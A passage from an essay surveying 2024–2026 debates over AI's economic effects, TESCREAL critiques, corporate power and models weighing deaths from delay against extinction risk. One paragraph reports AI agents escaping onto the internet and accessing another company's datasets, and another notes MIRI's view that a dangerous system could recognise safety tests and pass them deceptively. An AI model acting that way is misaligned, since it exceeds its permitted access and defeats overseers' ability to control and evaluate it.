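Programmers provide better evidence about output because their tools record what they do. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* combined three experiments on 4,867 developers, a random selection of whom were given an early coding assistant. Those who used it completed 26% more tasks, and less experienced developers gained most.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied newer tools at a medium-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a target of doubling the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which colleagues normally review before merging it. The company paid for AI tools without usage limits, so conditions for success were unusually good.

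He and colleagues had data on 802 developers. Among the 564 who were active in at least three months, monthly pull requests per active developer rose by a factor of 2.09, from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. To separate AI's effect from other changes at the company, He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI, relative to other developers in the same month. They estimated mainly from this comparison that AI raised output by 46%, but the figure is uncertain because developers chose when and how much to use AI. Two other methods gave average gains of only about 14% and 18%. Neither was statistically significant at the 5% level, though these methods may underestimate an effect that grows with use.

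The typical pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, so the developers did not reach the target just by splitting their work into smaller pieces. The number of pull requests tripled while the number of reviewers grew by only half, so each reviewer had twice as many to handle. Humans reviewed 68% of pull requests, down from 89%, and commented on fewer of them. AI reviewed 84%, up from about 19%. The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, so quality did not obviously collapse, but this measure misses many defects.

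The company's target measured only merged changes. It did not cover the heavier load on reviewers or the rise in work outside normal hours from 7% to 11% of activity. A union could have raised both issues when the company set the target.

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They matched each person who adopted AI with a similarly active user from the same week a year earlier. Using all three generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work alone, raised commits (saved sets of changes) by 180%, projects by 50% and finished releases by only 30%. More new apps appeared in most of the four app marketplaces they examined, but total use of new apps did not rise.

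Demirer and colleagues attribute the shrinking gains to stages that still depend on people, such as reviewing code and deciding what to release. In principle, faster coding benefits these people by making their work more valuable, but companies may then automate that work too. The company that He and colleagues studied dealt with its bottleneck partly by automating reviews.

In a well-known forecast, *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), Acemoglu estimated that AI would raise total factor productivity, meaning output from a given amount of labour and capital, by at most 0.66% over ten years. He multiplied 4.6%, the share of the economy's tasks that he expected AI to affect, by an average cost saving of 14.4%. Both numbers relied on studies of early tools. Agents in 2026 handle whole programming tasks, and the gains in software suggest that his numbers were much too low for that industry.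 Neither software study measures the whole economy, but the gap between commits and releases supports economists' warnings that large gains on single tasks would shrink before they reached final output.

A low forecast is not reassuring for workers, because software that is barely cheaper than people can harm wages more than software that is far cheaper, as in the tax example.

### The accelerationist reply

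Spinning illustrates Andreessen's argument that cheaper goods lead to new jobs. If the 1779 riots against spinning machines had succeeded, cloth would have stayed expensive and the boom in weaving would not have happened. Any defence of existing tasks has to account for the jobs and goods it would prevent.

In *Misunderstanding the British Industrial Revolution Is Reinforcing Technology Pessimism About AI*, the technology think tank ITIF disputes the claim that British wages stagnated as productivity rose. Acemoglu and Johnson report estimates of the rise in average real wages between 1770 and 1833 that range from 8% to 40%. ITIF could therefore be right that the average worker gained, although even 40% is only about half a percent a year. But the average doesn't show what happened to the weavers, and an economy can grow richer while a large group of people becomes much poorer and never recovers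 within their working lives.

Accelerationists have a good case against a permanent ban on automated cranes. If a port needs 20 drivers but a contract makes it employ 100, everyone who buys imported goods helps to pay the other 80. Installing the cranes and compensating the drivers generously would often be cheaper. But the writers' agreement does less to preserve old methods, because writers and studios can use AI where both want to, and they renegotiate the terms every few years.

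The labour critics' harder problem is predicting which technologies will help workers. Spinning machines were plainly automation, yet they gave handloom weavers their best years. An official in 1770 who funded only technologies that created new tasks might have rejected them. This is a reason to be wary of letting governments choose which AI products are pro-worker. It is a much weaker objection to rules that share the gains and give workers a say, because those rules can help however a technology turns out.

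### Bargaining, notice, taxes and income

Labour critics care most about bargaining rights, but these are harder to use than Hollywood's example suggests. A few studios hire most screenwriters, and a strike can stop production, but only about 6% of American private-sector workers belong to a union. Freelancers who lose online work are in a worse position, because American competition law generally treats self-employed people who agree on prices as a cartel. Legislators who want to control AI through bargaining would have to extend it well beyond existing unions, for instance by setting up industry-wide negotiations.

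Rules on notice and consent can work without a strike. An employer might have to tell staff before using AI to allocate their work, or get an actor's permission before copying her voice. Consent gives a person more power than notice, but it doesn't suit every decision. If each of 500 employees could veto a new payroll system, the company might never replace the old one. Notice followed by compulsory bargaining is a reasonable compromise if someone can enforce the result.

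Taxes can also lead companies to automate. Suppose a task costs $100 in wages or $110 in software, and the government taxes labour at 25% and software at 5%. The company pays $125 for the worker or $115.50 for the software, so it automates even though the software costs more before tax. Acemoglu and colleagues list correcting this kind of imbalance among nine policy directions. Taxing both equally would remove the distortion. A special tax on robots would go further and discourage the use of machines that really are better, as accelerationists fear.

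Income support helps people whom bargaining doesn't cover. Hazra and colleagues want support for displaced workers and collective licences that pay creators when developers train AI on their work. They think AI safety researchers should treat workers' loss of jobs and of control over their work as a safety problem. Left accelerationists would instead welcome automation and pay everyone a basic income.

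But money would not settle the whole dispute. By 1820 cotton factories paid more than handloom weaving, yet hundreds of thousands of people still wove by hand. Acemoglu and Johnson think this was mostly because there were too few other jobs, but they accept that some weavers did not want to give up their independence for factory discipline. A basic income would have fed those weavers without giving them any say in how the factories were run.

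## 2024–2026: critical scholars on present harm and concentrated power

Labour critics want workers to have a say over the AI their employers buy. Critical scholars want the same for everyone an AI system affects, including people who have no contract with its owner, such as benefits claimants or families living next to a data centre. They also argue that talk of superintelligence, whether hopeful or fearful, makes these people easier to ignore.

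### Research led by the people affected

The computer scientist Timnit Gebru launched DAIR in December 2021, a year to the day after she lost her job as co-leader of Google's AI ethics team. She recalls in DAIR's *Second Year Anniversary* (2023) that one of the institute's first tasks was to write down how it would do research. Baker and Wee (2024) turned that research philosophy into an illustrated pamphlet, *Research Philosophy Zine*.

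DAIR's *Towards truly community-centered research* has seven sections: community, trust and time, knowledge production, redistribution, accountability, interrogating power, and imagination. Each consists mostly of questions for researchers to ask themselves. The first principle is that people with first-hand experience of a technology's harms should drive research on its ethics. Other principles are that researchers should share money and credit with these people, because taking part is work, and should study the people who run technology companies as closely as academics usually study the poor.

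Suppose a city buys software that flags benefit claims as possible fraud. A conventional researcher might measure its error rate, publish a paper and leave, which DAIR calls "parachuting". Under DAIR's philosophy, claimants would help choose the research question, and they might ask why the city scores them at all, which a lower error rate wouldn't answer.

The philosophy helps less when affected people disagree. If the software also lets the city pay honest claims in a day instead of a month, some claimants will want to keep it. DAIR tells researchers to ask themselves whom they should listen to but gives no procedure for deciding.

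Gebru also wants many organisations around the world to build small models for particular tasks. Her example is Lesan, a translation startup run by a DAIR fellow, Asmelash Teka. Some people advised him to close it because big companies claimed that one model could handle every language. Gebru said in 2023 that organisations like his outperformed the big models. General models have improved so much since then that performance is now an unreliable reason to prefer small ones. Her other reason is that a language's speakers should profit from technology built on their words, which applies even if a large company's translations are better.

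### What TESCREAL joins together

Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres proposed the acronym TESCREAL in 2023 for seven overlapping ideologies, and published their full argument in the journal *First Monday* in April 2024. They think so many companies are trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that could do almost any mental task a person can, because these ideologies made it seem like the most important project in the world. Torres describes each ideology in *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*, published in Truthdig.

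| Letters | Ideology | Main idea |
|---|---|---|
| **T** | Transhumanism | Technology should turn people into superior "posthumans" |
| **E** | Extropianism | The first organised transhumanist movement, from the late 1980s |
| **S** | Singularitarianism | Technology, perhaps through self-improving AI, will soon change too fast for people to understand |
| **C** | Cosmism, in its modern form | Humans will merge with machines and remake the universe |
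| **R** | Rationalism | People can train themselves to reason better; the movement grew up around the LessWrong forum |
| **EA** | Effective altruism | People should find the ways of doing good that achieve most |
| **L** | Longtermism | Effects on the far future matter enormously, because most people who could ever live would live then |

In *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a summary of the 2024 paper, Jaiswal (2025) writes that Gebru and Torres find four things that the ideologies share. They have common origins and many of the same members. They expect either a utopia or an apocalypse. Discriminatory attitudes, especially a preoccupation with IQ, are widespread among their followers. Billionaires have given the ideologies great influence.

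Gebru and Torres trace the origins of these ideas to eugenics. In the first wave they describe, which began with the Victorian scientist Francis Galton, eugenicists tried to improve the population by controlling who had children. In the second, in the 1990s, advocates hoped to use genetic engineering to change people within a single generation. Transhumanism connects the two waves through the biologist Julian Huxley, an early transhumanist who was president of the British Eugenics Society from 1959 to 1962.

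Torres also cites living members as evidence, including the philosopher Nick Bostrom, a leading writer on existential risk. Bostrom once listed as one such risk the possibility that intellectually talented people would have too few children. In the 1990s he sent the Extropians' mailing list an email claiming that Black people were less intelligent than white people. He repudiated the email in 2023, though Torres thinks he avoided withdrawing the claim about race.

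On this account, accelerationists and safety advocates belong to one family because they hope for the same future, which Torres describes as a civilisation of immortal posthumans spread across the galaxies, with AGI as the quickest way there. As AGI seemed to get closer, some believers began to fear that it would kill everyone and destroy that future. Others thought the danger was small, including Andreessen, who for a while called himself a "TESCREAList" in his Twitter profile.

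Torres develops the comparison in Truthdig's *'Effective Accelerationism' and the Pursuit of Cosmic Utopia*, written after OpenAI's board dismissed Altman. Torres would place e/acc and effective altruism about an inch apart on a five-foot-wide map of ideologies, with AI ethics three feet from both. Verdon and the longtermist William MacAskill both want a much larger civilisation that settles space and regard stagnation as a serious danger. Verdon says his indifference to biological bodies sets him apart from transhumanists, but Torres points out that most transhumanists would also accept conscious machines as successors.

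### Whether shared origins matter

The main reply is Brennan's *The "TESCREAL" Bungle*, published by Asterisk, a magazine with ties to effective altruism. Brennan accepts that Yudkowsky and Andreessen share assumptions that outsiders may miss, such as that human minds aren't unique and that AI will strongly shape the future. Brennan compares them to Democrats and Republicans, whose similarities a medieval peasant would notice. But Brennan argues that people can share the assumptions behind an argument without sharing beliefs. An effective altruist, for example, can worry about AI without wanting to live forever or settle other planets.

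An idea's ancestry also doesn't show whether it is true. Huxley helped to found the World Wildlife Fund, but his support for eugenics is not an argument against conservation. Likewise, the history of eugenics has no bearing on whether MIRI is right that nobody can verify an AI system's goals. That history is still a useful warning about values. If a laboratory ranks minds on a single scale of intelligence, it is fair to ask where the scale came from and whom it has harmed.

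The groups also want opposite policies. Yudkowsky wants a worldwide halt to large training runs and Andreessen wants no regulatory barriers to open models, so a category that covers both is of little use to a legislator. The distances on Torres's map reflect people's hopes for the distant future. A map of what people want governments to do about AI now would put Torres close to Yudkowsky because, as Brennan notes, Torres has also supported a moratorium on AI research, possibly a permanent one.

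Brennan thinks the real dispute is about facts. Someone who expects AI to kill everyone within 30 years has an excellent reason to worry, even without considering trillions of future people. This fits Koçak and colleagues' finding that few of the root causes of disagreement over existential risk were differences in values.

Torres argues more convincingly about what people might do if they believe the stakes are enormous. When asked how many people could be allowed to die to prevent AGI, Yudkowsky answered that enough people should survive to rebuild the population and perhaps reach the stars one day. Brennan replies that most people in these movements refuse to follow their arguments that far, but admits that they struggle to explain why they stop where they do. That is a good reason not to leave decisions about AI to them alone, even if they are right about the danger.

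### Hype, fear and market power

Torres concedes that Microsoft and Google also want profits, and profit may explain more than cosmic philosophy does. In *The AGI Mythology*, the AI Now Institute, a research group that studies the power of technology companies, cites a report that OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft defined AGI as AI that can generate $100 billion in profits, which an investor can want without any view on posthumans. AI Now argues that ChatGPT was also brilliant marketing, because companies could present it as proof that far bigger advances were about to arrive. Complaints about a power station or a stolen photograph can look petty when a cure for every disease seems to be a few years away.

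Emily Bender, a linguist, and Alex Hanna, a sociologist at DAIR, make a broader version of this case in their book *The AI Con* (2025). They regard "AI" as a marketing term for many kinds of automation, and they think enthusiasts and doomers both advertise the product by telling the public it is immensely powerful. They would rather people ask what a given system automates and who gains from it.

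In *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F*ck AI'?*, Luccioni and LaCroix (2026) argue, as Andreessen does, that warnings of catastrophe can lead to rules that protect big developers from smaller rivals. They add that such warnings give industry insiders authority over questions voters could otherwise decide, such as how much electricity data centres may use.

The theory could well describe some executives, but it doesn't show that the danger is imaginary. MIRI has no model to sell, and the ban it wants would destroy the market for frontier AI. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047, although a company that wanted safety rules to keep out competitors might have welcomed it. The theory also fits any statement an executive could make. Under it, calling a product either safe or dangerous would promote it, so neither statement is evidence for the theory.

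Public opposition to data centres also counts against the claim that extinction talk hides present harm. Luccioni and LaCroix report that this opposition became one of the most bipartisan issues of the 2026 American midterms, and that places from San Francisco to Thailand have paused construction. Warnings about extinction were louder than ever during this period, but they did not stop the public from noticing turbines and electricity bills. They may still use up legislators' time.

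*What Policymakers and the Public Need to Know* (Maréchal, 2026) combines the TESCREAL argument with the one about power. Maréchal notes that SpaceX's pitch to investors in June 2026 relied heavily on the claim that AGI or superintelligence is close, and that Elon Musk briefly became the first trillionaire as a result. That is a good reason to examine what people like Musk believe. But Maréchal calls those beliefs a cult and includes among them the expectation that AI will transform work and the economy, which many people now hold simply because they have watched the models improve.

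### What stronger AI has changed

Part of the critique relied on AI being weak. Luccioni and LaCroix cite an experiment in which programmers took 19% longer with AI tools. Those tools date from early 2025. Studies of software developers in 2026 found large increases in output, though smaller gains in finished releases. Luccioni and LaCroix also say that AGI may never exist. On one test of ten areas of human thinking, GPT-4 scored 27% in 2023 and GPT-5 scored 57% in 2025, and newer models have since overtaken both. Selling a model that works is not a "con", although a customer can pay too much for it.

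Loss of control is also no longer purely hypothetical. In July 2026, AI agents developed by OpenAI got onto the internet and accessed datasets held by Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Luccioni and LaCroix object that calling the agents "rogue" presented a corporate security failure as a quirk of the technology. They are right that OpenAI was responsible. But this present harm was also an example of the loss of control that safety advocates had warned about.

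Other parts of the critique don't depend on how capable AI is, and some apply more strongly to better models. A perfectly accurate fraud detector would still let a city harass people for small mistakes on a form. Better models could also make institutions more dependent on a few suppliers.

The same is true of Gebru and Torres's point about "unscoped" systems, which have no defined purpose. An engineer can test a bridge against a stated load, and a hospital can test a cancer-scanning model on scans. But nobody can design a complete test for a product sold to do anything, and each new ability adds uses that testers haven't tried. MIRI reaches a similar conclusion about testing from very different assumptions.

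Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025), who include Gebru's former co-leader at Google, Margaret Mitchell, argue that a widespread emphasis on AGI makes it harder for researchers to justify the goals they choose. If a laboratory says it wants to detect a disease earlier, the public knows how to judge it, which is not the case if the laboratory says it wants "general intelligence".

Better models don't reduce the air pollution around data centres either. xAI ran its Colossus 1 site on gas turbines to open without waiting for a grid connection, and the pollution led to protests and a lawsuit. Some of the critics' environmental figures are less reliable. Luccioni and LaCroix cite an estimate that AI agents would need 200 gigawatts, almost half of the average load on the American grid, to replace Google's 13.7 billion daily searches. That comes to about 350 watt-hours per search, roughly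 what a laptop uses in a working day. The estimate could be right only if even simple searches, such as checking tomorrow's weather, required long sessions of agent work.

### Changing the economy around AI

*The paradox of AI accelerationism and the promise of public interest AI* (2025), an editorial in Science by the computer scientist Chinasa Okolo, presents "public interest AI" as the inverse of accelerationism. Supporters of public interest AI want the technology to progress, but in ways that are fairer, more sustainable and subject to democratic control. For instance, a health service might commission a diagnostic model for a disease whose sufferers are too poor to attract a company. Okolo wants AI to follow public values and not only private interests, but the public disagrees about values, so somebody still has to choose between them.

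Daniel O'Neill and colleagues propose much larger changes in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*. As post-growth economists, they think rich countries should stop treating GDP growth as a goal. Unlike Bender and Hanna, they expect AI's abilities to keep growing very quickly and think it could pose a greater existential risk than climate change. Their main worry about e/acc is its faith in markets to guide technology. They argue that if companies compete for profit and speed, aligning a model with its developer's wishes won't align it with human wellbeing.

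They want to replace optimising with "satisficing", or meeting several minimum standards without pushing any one goal to an extreme. A water company's AI would have to supply every home and keep the river above a safe level, and it would earn no credit for selling more water once it had done both. The economist Kate Raworth's "Doughnut" applies the idea to whole societies. Its inner edge marks what people need, and its outer edge marks what the planet can bear.

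O'Neill and colleagues also want caps on resources, because greater efficiency alone may not reduce their use. Suppose new chips halve the energy each query needs, and people make three times as many queries because they are cheaper. Energy use would then rise by half. A government cap at the old level would still allow twice as many queries as before. Such a cap would also limit large training runs, so it might appeal to safety advocates who care little about the environment.

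They suggest turning AI laboratories into collectively owned non-profits, or creating an international public laboratory like CERN, the European particle physics centre. Citizens' assemblies would help set policy. Developers would favour specialised tools over agents that make decisions for people, and governments would use the gains from AI to guarantee jobs in fields such as care and teaching.

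O'Neill and colleagues' weakest claim is that developing AI in a growing economy would train it to pursue growth. A model learns from the examples and rewards its developers choose, and raising GDP is not usually one of those rewards. A cooperative that rewarded a model for pleasing its members could still produce the misaligned goals MIRI describes. OpenAI's board could not keep Altman out even though a non-profit controlled the company. O'Neill and colleagues are more convincing about competition, since a single public laboratory would have no commercial rival to beat. But governments compete too, and a laboratory that China or the United States refused to join would not end the race.

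### Opposing "AI" in general

By November 2026 some critical scholars were worried about their own side. In a joint paper, Sasha Luccioni, who studies AI's environmental effects, and the philosopher Travis LaCroix argue that "AI" can mean a statistical method, a chatbot, a data centre or an imaginary superintelligence, and that what is true of one may be false of another.

Companies benefit from this confusion. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has said that the world will burn much more fossil fuel for several years but should "lean into AI" to become sustainable. Luccioni and LaCroix reply that the programs most useful for climate research are mostly small predictive models, while large language models are driving the construction of data centres. A protester who condemns all "AI" makes the same mistake as Huang and supports the companies' picture of AI as a single, unstoppable force.

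Blanket hostility to AI can also hurt the people it is meant to protect. Writers have lost book deals over suspicions that they used AI, and the accusations have fallen disproportionately on Black and other nonwhite authors. Early studies found that AI-detection software was biased against people writing in a second language.

Luccioni and LaCroix compare the public mood to a "moral panic", in which outrage far exceeds the harm. That description fits some witch hunts against authors, but not objections to turbines near people's homes. In a 2026 study they cite, 85% of the visual artists surveyed refused to use generative AI at all. Such refusal can also be reasonable, because an illustrator has no time to investigate how each company obtained its training images, and a simple rule may serve her well enough.

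They also go too far in saying that policies to govern "AI" must fail if the term has no clear meaning. By their own account, the European Union's AI Act has required providers to mark AI-generated content since August 2026, and OpenAI and Anthropic responded by adopting watermarks. A broad definition can work if the law attaches a specific duty to it. Their advice to name the system and the harm is still good. Canada's proposed AI law, for example, stalled and failed partly because it left "high-impact systems" for later regulations to define.

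### Refusal, competition and liability

A right to refuse a system follows most directly from DAIR's philosophy, but people can exercise it only if they have a real alternative. If a claimant who rejects the fraud software must wait six months for a human decision, she will probably accept the software. Collective refusal is harder to justify, because a town that votes against an AI system may take it away from residents who would benefit. The case for refusal is strongest where those who refuse would bear most of the harm and others can still use the system elsewhere.

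Luccioni and LaCroix want governments to strengthen competition law, which would deal with the concentration of power. A regulator could, for example, stop a company that owns both data centres and models from overcharging rival developers for computing. Safety advocates may object, because splitting three frontier developers into nine could make each less willing to wait. Such a split would also do little about discrimination if all nine sold the same kind of hiring software.

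Publicly owned computers would let universities and small language communities train models without renting from those companies. But governments have military aims, and Gebru wants research money that depends on neither weapons nor corporate profit. An independent panel could allocate computing time, as committees of astronomers do for telescopes.

Affected people can influence a system's design only if officials ask them before buying the system. A citizens' assembly chosen by lottery would let ordinary residents give their views, but it might include only one or two benefit claimants. So the city would also need to pay claimants for advice on the system and publish what it changed in response.

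Liability for present harm requires the least change to existing law and institutions. When a chatbot misled an Air Canada passenger about a refund, the airline suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. A Canadian tribunal rejected this argument in 2024 and made the airline pay. A German court has also held chatbot operators liable for false statements their systems generate. Families are now suing OpenAI over deaths, alleging that ChatGPT's conversational design encouraged delusions. Luccioni and LaCroix point out that ordinary rules on negligence and consumer protection can cover such cases without anyone having to settle what AI is.

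But people can sue only over harms they know about. The Air Canada passenger had a record of what the chatbot told him. A job applicant rejected by a program may never learn that it scored her, so a right to compensation would help her little unless employers also had to disclose the program and let outsiders check its results.

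## 2024–2026: putting numbers on the cost of delay

Critical scholars focus on the people AI harms, while Andreessen argues that people will die if it comes late. Since late 2023, economists and philosophers have tried to weigh the deaths from delay against the chance that AI kills everyone. Their calculations give accelerationists their strongest argument, but the results vary greatly with assumptions about medicine, wealth and future generations.

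### A break-even point

About 60 million of the world's 8.2 billion people die each year. Suppose AI would either end all deaths on the day it arrived or kill everyone. A year's delay then means 60 million deaths. If researchers use the year to make AI safer, each percentage point they take off the risk of extinction saves 82 million lives on average, so the lives saved equal the lives lost when the risk falls by about 0.73 percentage points. People now alive should therefore want to wait if a year's work would cut the risk from 10% to 9%, but not if it would cut the risk only to 9.5%.

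Someone who puts the total risk below 0.7%, as Andreessen seems to, can reject a one-year delay however researchers would use the time. MIRI's leaders put the risk above 90%, so for them a year's delay would be worthwhile even if it removed only a hundredth of that risk.

Assuming that AI could end all deaths is very generous. If it could prevent only a tenth of them, a year's delay would result in 6 million preventable deaths, and the break-even point would fall to 0.073 percentage points, less than one in a thousand. Counting years of life instead of lives lowers it further. If patients saved from one disease gained ten years each, while extinction took about forty from the average person, the break-even point would be about 0.02 percentage points.

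Delaying AI by a year can lead to another year's worth of deaths even if medicine changes slowly, since new drugs need trials and factories. If AI arrived in 2030 and ended deaths by 2050, a year's delay would move the end of deaths to 2051, and another year's worth of people would die. Slow medicine reduces the harm of delay only if other work continues in the meantime, such as countries building the clinics they will need.

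Extinction would also prevent future people from existing. If humanity would otherwise have another 100 billion descendants, a year's delay would be worthwhile if it cut the risk of extinction by about 0.06 percentage points, even if AI would end all deaths. In his 2003 essay *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom applied this reasoning to a civilisation that spread through space and could last for billions of years. He argued that lowering existential risk by one percentage point would then justify a delay of more than ten million years.

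However, waiting also prolongs our exposure to other dangers, such as nuclear war or an engineered plague. If those carry a yearly extinction risk of 0.1%, and a well-aligned AI would remove it, a year's delay must cut the extinction risk from AI by at least 0.1 percentage points to be worthwhile, however many descendants we count.

### Bostrom on people alive today

More than twenty years later, Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, asked when people now alive should want superintelligence, setting aside future generations. He compared humanity to a patient who will die of severe heart disease and is considering an operation that might kill them sooner.

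His simplest calculation gives the average person 40 more years without superintelligence. If superintelligence kept everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, life expectancy would be about 1,400 years. A person who wanted only to live as long as possible would accept a risk x of immediate death whenever

$$(1-x)\times 1400 > 40,$$

which allows a risk of up to 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%.

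The 97% figure compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. Few people want to wait forever, and even MIRI would allow superintelligence once scientists agreed it was safe. Bostrom's second model is more useful because it includes waiting. The best delay is

$$t^* = \frac{1}{r}\ln\left(\frac{p_0\,(m_0+r)}{m_0-m_1}\right),$$

where p₀ is the risk of catastrophe if the launch happens today, r is the rate at which safety work shrinks it, and m₀ and m₁ are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch. If the logarithm is zero or negative, the best time is now.

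Suppose the risk today is 20%. If safety work removes 1% of the remaining risk each year, the best choice is to launch at once, because waiting achieves too little. If it removes 10% a year, the best delay is about eight months. The best delay rises to 30 months at 50% a year, but falls to 15 months at 90%, because the work is soon done.

These delays are probably too short. To get a life expectancy of 40 years from a constant death rate, Bostrom sets the rate at one in 40, or 2.5% a year. That implies about 205 million deaths in the first year, over three times the 170,000 a day he gives elsewhere in the paper. Most people die late in life, so a short wait costs fewer lives than his model implies. With the actual death rate of about 0.75%, the best delay in the 10% case rises from eight months to about 11 years. (The true answer would be somewhat lower, because people now alive would grow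 older during the wait and die at a higher rate.)

Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest just after the first sufficiently capable system exists, when researchers can study that system and use it to help with their work. He therefore favours reaching that point quickly and then pausing for months or a few years before full deployment, an approach he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth." The length of the pause would depend on safety tests. In his model, a system with an 80% chance of causing catastrophe fails each test 80% of the time. MIRI expects a dangerous system to recognise a test and pass it, in which case the pause would produce false confidence.

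Somebody would also have to enforce the pause. Bostrom likes the idea of a leading developer using its lead to take extra precautions, since such a pause ends by itself when a rival catches up. But he puts current leads at a few months. A longer pause would need governments, and he lists many ways they could get it wrong. They might exempt military projects, drive the work into secret laboratories, build an oppressive system of enforcement, or never lift the ban.

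No single launch date suits everyone. An 80-year-old with heart failure has little to lose from an early launch and may not live to see a late one, while a healthy ten-year-old can wait decades for a safer system. Bostrom thinks that giving extra weight to the worst off would usually favour an earlier date, because they tend to be sick, old or poor. The argument is reasonable, but acting on it would let an authority risk the child's life for the 80-year-old's benefit without either's consent.

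In a discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* on the forum LessWrong, Bostrom wrote that he would not argue that counting only existing people is correct, or that it is his overall view. The paper is therefore compatible with his 2003 essay. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström still read it as a case for accelerationism, which, in *Full speed ahead*, he called "abhorrent" in present circumstances. The paper is more cautious than that suggests, since its conclusion includes a pause and does not recommend any particular policy. But a reader who remembers only the 97% figure could easily take the paper as a justification for rushing.

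### How much wealth is worth a risk of extinction

Longer life is only one of the benefits accelerationists promise. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the Stanford economist Charles Jones asks how much danger people should accept to become richer. He imagines a society that can use a powerful AI for as many years, T, as it likes. Consumption per person grows at a rate g while the AI runs, so after T years it is e^(gT) times as high. Each year of use also carries a risk δ of extinction, so the chance of surviving all T years is e^(−δT).

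To keep the mathematics simple, Jones treats all the growth and danger as happening at once, after which the survivors enjoy their new income forever. They should keep using the AI until

$$v(c)=\frac{g}{\delta}.$$

Here v(c) is the value people place on a year of life, divided by what they consume in a year. For Americans it is about 6, because they value a year of life at roughly $250,000 and consume about $40,000.

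Suppose AI raises growth (g) to 10% a year and carries a 1% yearly risk of extinction (δ). Then g/δ is 10, and people should run the AI until they are rich enough to value a year of life at ten times their consumption. How long that takes depends on γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people consume more.

| γ | Years of use | Rise in consumption | Chance of extinction |
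|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 40 | 55-fold | 33% |
| **2** | 4.5 | 57% | 4% |
| **3** | 2.4 | 27% | 2% |

When γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to wellbeing, so wellbeing can keep rising without limit as people get richer. When γ is 2, the wellbeing from a year of life is 7 − 1/c, where c is consumption relative to today's. This is 6 now and can never exceed 7, so even unlimited wealth would improve life by only a sixth, which is a poor reason to risk lives. Jones considers values of γ above 1 more realistic.

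The result is just as sensitive to the level of risk. With γ at 1, raising the yearly risk from 1% to 2% changes the best policy from 40 years of AI use to none, because g/δ falls to 5, which is already below 6. Nobody knows the actual risk, and Jones says he made up both figures.

In a second model, society takes a single risk when it adopts AI, and Jones calculates the highest risk worth taking. With γ at 2, that limit is 4.9% for growth of 10% a year and only 7.1% for immediate, infinite consumption. But if 10% growth comes with medical advances that halve the death rate and raise life expectancy from 100 to 200 years, the limit rises to 29%. With γ at 3, the medical advances raise it from 1.9% to 26.5%. Extra years of life don't lose value the way extra money does, and a person can weigh them directly against the chance of dying.

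This weakens Andreessen's claim that everything good follows from growth, at least for people who are already comfortable. They have a much better reason to accept risk for a cure than for a larger economy. Poor people gain more from extra income, so they may reasonably accept more risk. Yet a farmer in Malawi has no say over when an American company trains its next model, and may not share in the profits if it goes well.

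Giving weight to future generations has a less predictable effect here than in *Astronomical Waste*. If AI brings wealth but no medical advances, giving them more weight pushes the acceptable risk towards zero. If AI also halves the death rate, Jones finds that the acceptable risk can rise above 90%, because every later generation would live longer too. But Jones is again comparing adopting AI now with never adopting it, and people who waited ten years for a safer version would lose only ten years of the benefits.

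Jones acknowledges that it may be better to wait while safety work reduces the risk. Houlden added the option of waiting in *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'*, and in August 2025 reported a coding error in the original results on pauses. After the correction, pausing was better than not pausing in some cases.

### Waiting to see what goes wrong

Governments can also let some parts of the economy use AI before others. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) examines how fast adoption should spread when mistakes are hard to undo. Its example is a school system that comes to depend on chatbots and can't remove them after finding that they harm learning.

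In the main example, there is a 20% chance that the technology will have disastrous uses. If it does, the disaster takes 20 years to appear on average, and half of the sectors that have adopted the technology can't abandon it. After 20 years without a disaster, the chance that one is coming has fallen to about 8%, and after 40 years to about 3%. A sector should adopt the technology when its immediate gain exceeds the expected cost of being unable to abandon it. Sectors where little can go wrong should therefore adopt it first, and adoption should speed up later if no disaster occurs.

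In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, the best path for adopting AI takes about 40 years to reach every sector if AI adds 0.6 percentage points to normal growth of 2% a year, and almost 60 years if it adds 1.8 points. The better technology spreads more slowly because they assume that a more capable system does more damage when people misuse it. Faster growth also makes the distant future more valuable, so a short delay loses relatively little, while a permanent mistake loses a lot.

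The slow timetable depends on large damages, in this example one to five times the sector's entire output. Where damages are smaller than the benefits, faster growth is a reason to adopt sooner. This could be true of a hospital's cancer-scanning model, since doctors can check its results and stop using it.

Acemoglu and Lensman's model also assumes that people learn about the dangers equally fast however many sectors use the technology. Accelerationists would say that people learn faster when use is wider, because engineers made aircraft and lifts safer by studying what went wrong in ordinary use. Acemoglu and Lensman accept that early use might teach people something, which would be a reason to experiment in a few sectors. This reasoning seems right only for faults that show up quickly and in small numbers.

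Companies left to themselves will adopt AI too fast, because other people bear part of the damage. They may also adopt it in the wrong order. A social media company could profit from AI that spreads disinformation, so it might adopt early even if it did more harm than anyone else. Taxing every sector at the same rate would slow everyone down but wouldn't change who went first. Acemoglu and Lensman prefer taxes based on each sector's likely damage or, where regulators don't know enough to set them, a temporary ban in the most dangerous sectors. Regulators often lack the detailed knowledge such taxes require, but for a ban they only need to identify the worst cases.

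Acemoglu and Lensman's argument is about where people use AI, so a government could follow their advice without slowing research. None of this shows that developers should stop building better models.

### Barnett and Mechanize

In April 2025 Matthew Barnett, Tamay Besiroglu and Ege Erdil launched Mechanize, a company that builds simulated workplaces and tests for training AI. Their announcement, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *You Better Mechanize*, gave the goal as "the full automation of the economy." Technology executives had usually told reporters that AI would assist workers, but according to The Star's *This AI company wants to take your job* (2025), Mechanize's founders openly expected to automate most white-collar jobs eventually.

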